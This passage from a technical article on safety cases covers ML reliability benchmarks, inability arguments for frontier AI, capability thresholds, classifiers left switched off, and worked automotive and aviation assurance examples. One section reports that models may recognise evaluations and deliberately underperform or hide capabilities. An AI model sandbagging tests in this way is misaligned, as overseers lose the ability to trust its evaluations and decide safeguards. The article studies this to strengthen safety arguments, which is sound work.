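Suppose a letter contains no dose, and the model gives a probability of 90% to "not stated", 6% to a number starting with 5 and 4% to one starting with 1. If the schema allows only numbers, the mask removes "not stated" and the other two probabilities rise to 60% and 40%. The pharmacy then receives an ordinary-looking dose, although the model gave only a 10% probability to any number at all. Adding "not stated" to the permitted values avoids this, provided the ordering program can handle it.

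### Right once and right every time

The ordering program needs a correct dose from every letter, but most benchmarks do not measure that kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests it with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

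The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. On average, they were unreliable on about 19 of the 136 question families, although each could answer correctly at least some of the time in every family.

Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a component that reads typed letters should do better than one that interprets pictures. But the result still shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, which is why a team should test the dose component several times on each letter, and on the same letter with small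 changes in wording.

A single wrong answer is equally weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. One model in the same test was consistently right in only 18.6% of the families, yet it answered correctly at least once in more than 98% of them. These occasional successes matter for a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, just as occasional failures matter for the dose component.

### Claims that a model is unable to cause harm

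AI developers sometimes argue that a model needs no safeguard against a particular harm because it cannot cause that harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. It is an output premise, in the terms used for the speed routine. The domain *D* contains everything that users might ask, and the range *R* contains every output that would not give serious help towards the harm. If all outputs lie in *R*, a filter for dangerous outputs is unnecessary, just like a range check on a number that cannot leave its limits.

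The evidence for a bound on "serious help" is much weaker than for a numeric bound. A program can compare a speed with 255, but it can't test for serious help this way, and the help may build up over many conversations. No one can prove the bound from the model's weights either. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that developers typically support such claims with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specific tasks. According to the paper, these claims were then developers' main argument that their models would not cause catastrophic harm.

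*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what the argument has to establish:

1. Testers have identified the ways in which people or the model itself could cause the harm, and are about as good at this as real users would be.
2. They have designed substitute tasks that a model would have to manage before it could do the real thing.
3. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them.
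4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will still fail after any changes made while it is in use.

The fourth point is hard to establish, because a model can fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, reports that the model was "under-elicited" on one test of subversion strategy, enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result. Refusals can also look like inability, so outside testers at SecureBio used a version of OpenAI's model with its biological safeguards removed (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

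Rare successes cause a similar problem. If a model completes a task once in 200 tries, a test of 20 tries has a 90% chance of recording no successes, but a user who tries 1,000 times can expect five. By the rule of three, even 100 failures in a row only show that the success rate is probably below 3%.

A model might also do badly on purpose. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its latest risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and could temporarily lower their performance on dangerous tasks. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. Repeating a test does not help if the model underperforms every time.

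The fifth point can stop being true long after the tests. A model that fails a task because it cannot run programs may succeed once a customer connects it to a tool that runs them, and further training can add knowledge it lacked. The original result then no longer covers the system in use, just as the analysis of horizontal bias for Ariane 4 did not cover Ariane 5 when the software was reused there.

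### Claude Opus 4 and later decisions

Anthropic's scaling policy defines capability thresholds and the protections a model needs when it reaches them. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that the stronger protections also apply if the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. The safeguard therefore applies by default when evidence is missing. A SPARK team follows the same rule when it keeps every run-time check that GNATprove cannot prove unnecessary.

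A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need stronger protections. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found its performance qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, but could no longer rule it out.

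Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections anyway, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. They included tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate language models that check inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and would moderately increase computing costs. It still relied on an inability argument for the next, stricter set of protections, which it concluded the model did not need.

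Version 3 of the policy keeps the protections for all of Anthropic's models, even though the uncertainty about one model has passed, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In February 2026 the company took a similar precaution at the next level. NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* that Claude Opus 4.6 was approaching that threshold, and that Anthropic applied stricter scrutiny in advance without settling whether the model had crossed it.

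OpenAI faced the same question about cyberattacks in August 2026. Its highest threshold, "critical", covers models that can find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software, or attack well-protected systems, without human help. Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out this level for a model still in development (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). The company paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements and moved development into isolated environments. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not classified the model as critical (*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

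By November, OpenAI had determined that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to passages of its system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released the model with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. The case for release can no longer rest on the model's inability to cause cybersecurity harm, so it depends on the safeguards.

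### Safeguards that were switched off

A safeguard also has an implementation premise, which is that it is running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap began in May 2025, when the company first released a model with these classifiers. Constantin (2026) gives the number of chats affected in the title, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A French news report from Clubic, *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, puts the number of contractors at about 50,000.

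Anthropic later ran all the exchanges through another model, which flagged 1,197 of them. Most came from Anthropic staff or deliberate safety tests. People reviewed the other 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

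According to Clubic, one internal setting had turned off both blocking and the logging of alerts. The logs from those platforms would therefore have contained no alerts even if someone was misusing the models.

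## Writing the argument into a safety case and keeping it true

Changing a single setting can make a claim in a safety case false even though the document stays the same. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing each premise as a separate claim and recording its evidence, the known reasons to doubt it, the person responsible for it, and the events that require that person to review it. Reviewers can then challenge each claim separately, and the team can see which claims a change affects.

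### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) included defeaters in their safety-case templates for autonomous systems with learned components. The consultancy Adelard produced the templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They consist of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims, and a claim that nobody justifies becomes an assumption.

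A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt it. Suppose a team claims that the gap reading never exceeds 200 metres, citing a million logged readings as evidence. A reading of 240 metres in another log would rebut the claim. Recording software that caps every value at 200 would undercut it, because the log would look the same whether or not the claim was true. Better logging could resolve the doubt about the software, but after a reading of 240 metres the team would have to change the claim or the car.

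Safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but often only implicitly, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. They suggest looking for personal bias, gaps in test coverage and hazards that the case omits, or writing a counter-case to refute the claim. They also held two workshops with outside experts on defeaters. The case grows as people challenge it, because each answer adds claims and evidence.

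Calculating how much confidence remains after a team has answered the defeaters is a research topic, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. In many cases, reviewers can only judge whether any remaining doubt matters.

### The brake-command network without an output check

A brake-command network computes three layers of weighted sums and ends in a sigmoid. Its engineers want to leave out the check that the command lies between 0 and 1. Both the network and the following case are invented.

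The input claim is that the network receives only ordinary numbers within the six stated limits. The evidence is a filter that accepts a reading only if it lies within its limits, which excludes NaN, and test results for NaN, infinity and values just outside each limit. If the filter rejects a reading, the network does not run and a conventional program slows the car. A reviewer raises the defeater that somebody could later connect a backup radar directly to the network. In response, the team has the network read from memory that only the filter can write to. The build script rejects any release in which another program has access to that memory.

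The output claim is that for every such input, the network returns a number from 0 to 1. The evidence is the calculation in the section on bounded outputs, which assumes that readings are at most 200 in magnitude and that the absolute weights in each sum total at most 10. The defeater is that retraining could increase the weights, so the team's build script adds up the absolute weights in each sum for every release and rejects any total above 10. This limit is far stricter than 32-bit arithmetic requires, since totals of up to about a trillion would still not cause an overflow.

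The implementation claim is that the program in the car performs the analysed calculation in 32-bit arithmetic. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a record of the compiler and library versions, and a comparison of outputs on the car's own processor. The defeater is that software that prepares networks for such processors may convert them to half precision, whose largest finite number is 65,504. With weights of 5 and -5 in the third layer, the network could then add plus infinity to minus infinity, which gives NaN. The build script therefore also rejects any file in another number format. If the processor needs half precision, the team can reduce the limit on the weights to 6. The largest possible sum is then 6³ × 200 = 43,200, which leaves about a third of the format's range for rounding errors.

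*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conversion for a stop-sign detector. The developers train it with one software library, but the car's hardware needs a lighter one that stores the weights at lower precision, so they have to rerun their verification on that hardware. The new test results are suitable evidence for an error rate but not enough for a claim about every possible input, so the brake team also has to redo its calculation.

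The tolerance claim is that the car stays safe whatever command between 0 and 1 the network sends. This is false for a car that simply obeys the network, because a command of 0 is dangerous behind a stationary lorry. The engineers therefore have to add a conventional program that uses the radar to calculate how hard the car must brake to stop in time, and applies that value if the network's command is lower. When the radar shows nothing ahead, the program limits braking to 30%, which a driver following at a normal distance should be able to match.

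A reviewer objects that the radar detects stationary vehicles reliably only within 80 metres. The team therefore limits the network to speeds up to 26 metres per second (94 km/h), the limit already calculated for that distance with braking at 5 m/s². The reviewer could also object that the radar may miss a pedestrian. The team has to address this in the safety case too, but an output range check would not catch the failure, because a command of 0 is in range.

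| Premise | Owner | Events that reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensor engineer | New sensor or data connection, or more rejected readings than expected |
| Output | Machine learning engineer | Retrained model, new type of layer or wider input limits |
| Implementation | Software build engineer | New processor, compiler, library or number format |
| Tolerance | Vehicle safety engineer | New operating area, different brakes or higher speed limit |

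One event can reopen several claims. Suppose the manufacturer fits a radar with a range of 300 metres, and the sensor engineer widens the filter to match. The output calculation assumed 200 metres, so its owner has to repeat it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result is still far below the limit. In the half-precision version, the largest sum rises to 6³ × 300 = 64,800, only about 1% below the limit, and rounding errors could push it over. The team can keep the filter at 200 metres or retrain the network with a lower limit on its weights.

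If the company starts selling the car in a snowy region, the tolerance claim may fail even if the software hasn't changed. On packed snow, the car might brake at only 2 m/s², which would lower the highest speed from which it can stop within 80 metres from 26 to about 17 metres per second, or 61 km/h. The safety engineer can find the problem quickly if the case states the assumed braking rate next to the speed limit. The Ariane inquiry board wanted the operating limits of critical equipment to be declared for the same reason.

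### The stop-sign detector without a monitor

Another team wants to use the stop-sign detector without any monitor on its images or outputs. The team first chooses the domain and range that are easiest to defend. The domain contains every image the camera can deliver, and the range contains every correctly formatted list of signs, with positions inside the image and confidence scores between 0 and 1.

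The data type guarantees the input premise. The team can support the output premise with bounded final functions and limits on the accumulators, and the implementation premise with the same kind of evidence as for the brake network. The tolerance premise fails because an empty list is a permitted output. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed, a hazard that Paterson and colleagues describe. The brake network's radar program cannot calculate where a stop sign should be.

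The team could tighten the range so that the list must contain every stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres, with each position correct to within 1.2 metres. The rest of the car could probably tolerate every output in this range. But the output premise would then fail, because no detector can find a sign in an image of dense fog. It would still fail if the team restricted the input domain to the operational design domain (ODD), because the detector's requirements allow it to miss signs in 5% of frames there, and no verifier can prove that it finds every sign.

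Finally, the team could restrict the domain to the images the detector handles correctly (its scope). The argument then fails at the input premise, because nobody can tell in service which images those are.

| Assumed domain | Stated range | Where the argument breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Every image from the camera | Any correctly formatted list | Tolerance premise |
| Images inside the ODD | Every relevant sign, in the right place | Output premise |
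| Images the detector handles correctly | Every relevant sign, in the right place | Input premise |

The input premise is also weak in the ODD version if nothing monitors the conditions, because tests can show how much fog the detector tolerates but not how thick the fog will get where the car drives.

### Burton's safety contract

A team that cannot promise to find every sign can claim a success rate instead. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, begins with a strict assume-guarantee contract, in which the guarantee *G* must hold for every input that meets the assumptions *A*. Burton concedes that nobody can prove this for all inputs of a realistic system, and therefore also gives a probabilistic version:

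P(*G* holds | *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its guarantee. Each input counts toward this probability in proportion to how often it occurs in the ODD.

The probability of *G* given *A* excludes runs with a broken assumption, whereas the probability that *A* ⇒ *G* is true counts them as successes. In the earlier example, where the assumption failed in 30% of runs, excluding those runs gives 0.90 instead of 0.93. Burton states that a safety case needs further arguments that the assumptions are valid and remain so during operation, and expressly leaves these arguments out of the paper.

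The omitted part can contain most of the risk. Suppose the stop-sign detector finds the sign in 99.9% of approaches inside its ODD, which meets an acceptance criterion of 0.999. Another 2% of all approaches lie outside the ODD, perhaps because of thick fog, and there it finds only half of the signs. The overall share of missed signs is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.011

This is 11 times the rate the contract appears to allow, even though the contract holds. If a monitor recognised 90% of the approaches outside the ODD and the car always handled those safely, the share would fall to about 0.002. The monitor would help more than further improving the detector inside its ODD, which could lower the share by at most 0.001.

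Measuring the detector's success rate inside the ODD is also difficult. In practice, Burton estimates the failure rate as the share of test inputs on which the guarantee fails, counting every input equally. The tests must therefore include each condition about as often as it occurs on the road, but Burton warns that these frequencies can never be known perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. Paterson and colleagues instead recommend choosing verification data with an adversarial mindset, so that difficult cases appear more often than they do on the road.

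The two kinds of test set can give very different rates. Suppose the detector misses a sign in 20% of foggy frames and 2% of others. A test set with 30% foggy frames gives a miss rate of 7.4%, while on roads where 3% of frames are foggy the rate is about 2.5%. The difficult test set is better for finding faults. To estimate risk from it, the team has to weight each condition by how often it occurs and state the source of those weights in the safety case.

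Burton's guarantees can go beyond simple averages. They can require errors to be equally common across different kinds of input, or limit the number of successive errors. A limit on successive errors would suit the stop-sign detector better than a rate per frame. Burton expects that a convincing argument will be impossible for many applications unless the developers restrict where the system operates or accept that it will sometimes be unavailable. A shuttle bus on a fixed route with 12 stop signs, for example, could rely on a map and use the detector as a second source.

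### What AMLAS requires

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, addresses the assumptions that Burton leaves aside. It divides the safety argument for a learned component into six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to deploying it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires the deployment argument to cover erroneous inputs to the component, erroneous outputs from it, and assumptions that may become invalid during operation.

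The team has to predict the component's errors and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". It must then show that the system will detect and respond acceptably to any logged error that could violate a safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate assumptions with a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light level and returns control to the driver if the light falls too low. This response adds the assumption that the driver is ready to take over.

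The unmonitored stop-sign detector cannot meet these requirements, because missed signs are a predictable error that can violate a safety requirement and nothing in the car would detect them. The brake network can meet the requirements without an output range check, because the team has shown that its commands cannot leave the range while the other claims hold. The log must still record commands that are within range but too low, and the radar program is the response to them.

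AMLAS gives less guidance on the implementation premise. A team that uses a formal proof must claim that the mathematical model adequately represents the trained one, and that the proof's assumptions about the system and its surroundings are valid. The 2021 guidance does not develop this claim further. Paterson and colleagues later added a log of deployment assumptions, which covers hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs the component is likely to receive. The team must compare the real hardware and software with this log and show that any difference is harmless.

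Paterson and colleagues also distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that could make the safety requirements themselves unsuitable. They cite an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users encountered a hazard the designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the affected tissue on the accompanying map. Checking only the classification would not have revealed this error. The discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

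Such discoveries have to reach whoever is responsible for the tolerance premise, often a different company from the one that trained the model. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles that Hawkins's stop-sign guide applies, requires developers to report a component's known insufficiencies to the developers of the surrounding system. The car's engineers need to know, for instance, that the stop-sign detector tends to miss faded signs and that it misses the same sign in frame after frame, so that they can add a map or reduce the car's speed near junctions. "95% of frames" would be a poor report because it leaves out these patterns.

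### Binding rules, guidance and drafts

AMLAS and Adelard's templates are guidance, and Burton's contract is a research proposal, so using them does not automatically bring a regulator's approval. Aviation authorities are trying to turn similar ideas into rules, but most of the documents are still drafts. The table gives their status in autumn 2026, based on EASA's consultation list and other publications, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and the *WG-114* page on the website of the standards body EUROCAE.

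| Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | In force since 1 August 2024, with obligations taking effect in phases |
| EASA special condition SC-AI-01 | Requirement in projects where EASA applies it | Final since 19 April 2022 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Comments closed on 10 March 2026, responses still pending in September |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Planned rules for each area of aviation | Not yet published in September |
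| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Guidance | Draft, comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard | Draft in late October, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this framework to each area of aviation.

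In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that, under the framework, developers need evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". EASA suggests that authorities ask where the boundaries of that domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases. It also suggests asking how the operator will detect and manage drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A team that has recorded an owner and a list of reopening events for each claim could answer many of these questions from its safety case.

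The same paper discusses AI tools that companies use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output. By this principle, an AI model that writes proofs might need no qualification if a separate program checked every proof, as Rocq did for the 123 software libraries. A team that removed a range check based on an AI model's unverified assessment that the check was unnecessary would have to qualify the model.

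Guidance can become a requirement in a particular project through a special condition, which adds requirements for a product with features that existing rules do not cover. EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in one chapter of the agency's concept paper. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of that paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations that a person may supervise remotely or not at all. The tolerance premise is harder to defend in such operations because the applicant cannot rely on a pilot to correct a bad output.

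EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, are jointly writing ED-324 / ARP6983, a standard for developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The current target for publication is December 2026, six months later than the target given in slides from August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027. A team that bases its safety case on the draft should include the publication of the final standard among the events that reopen its claims.
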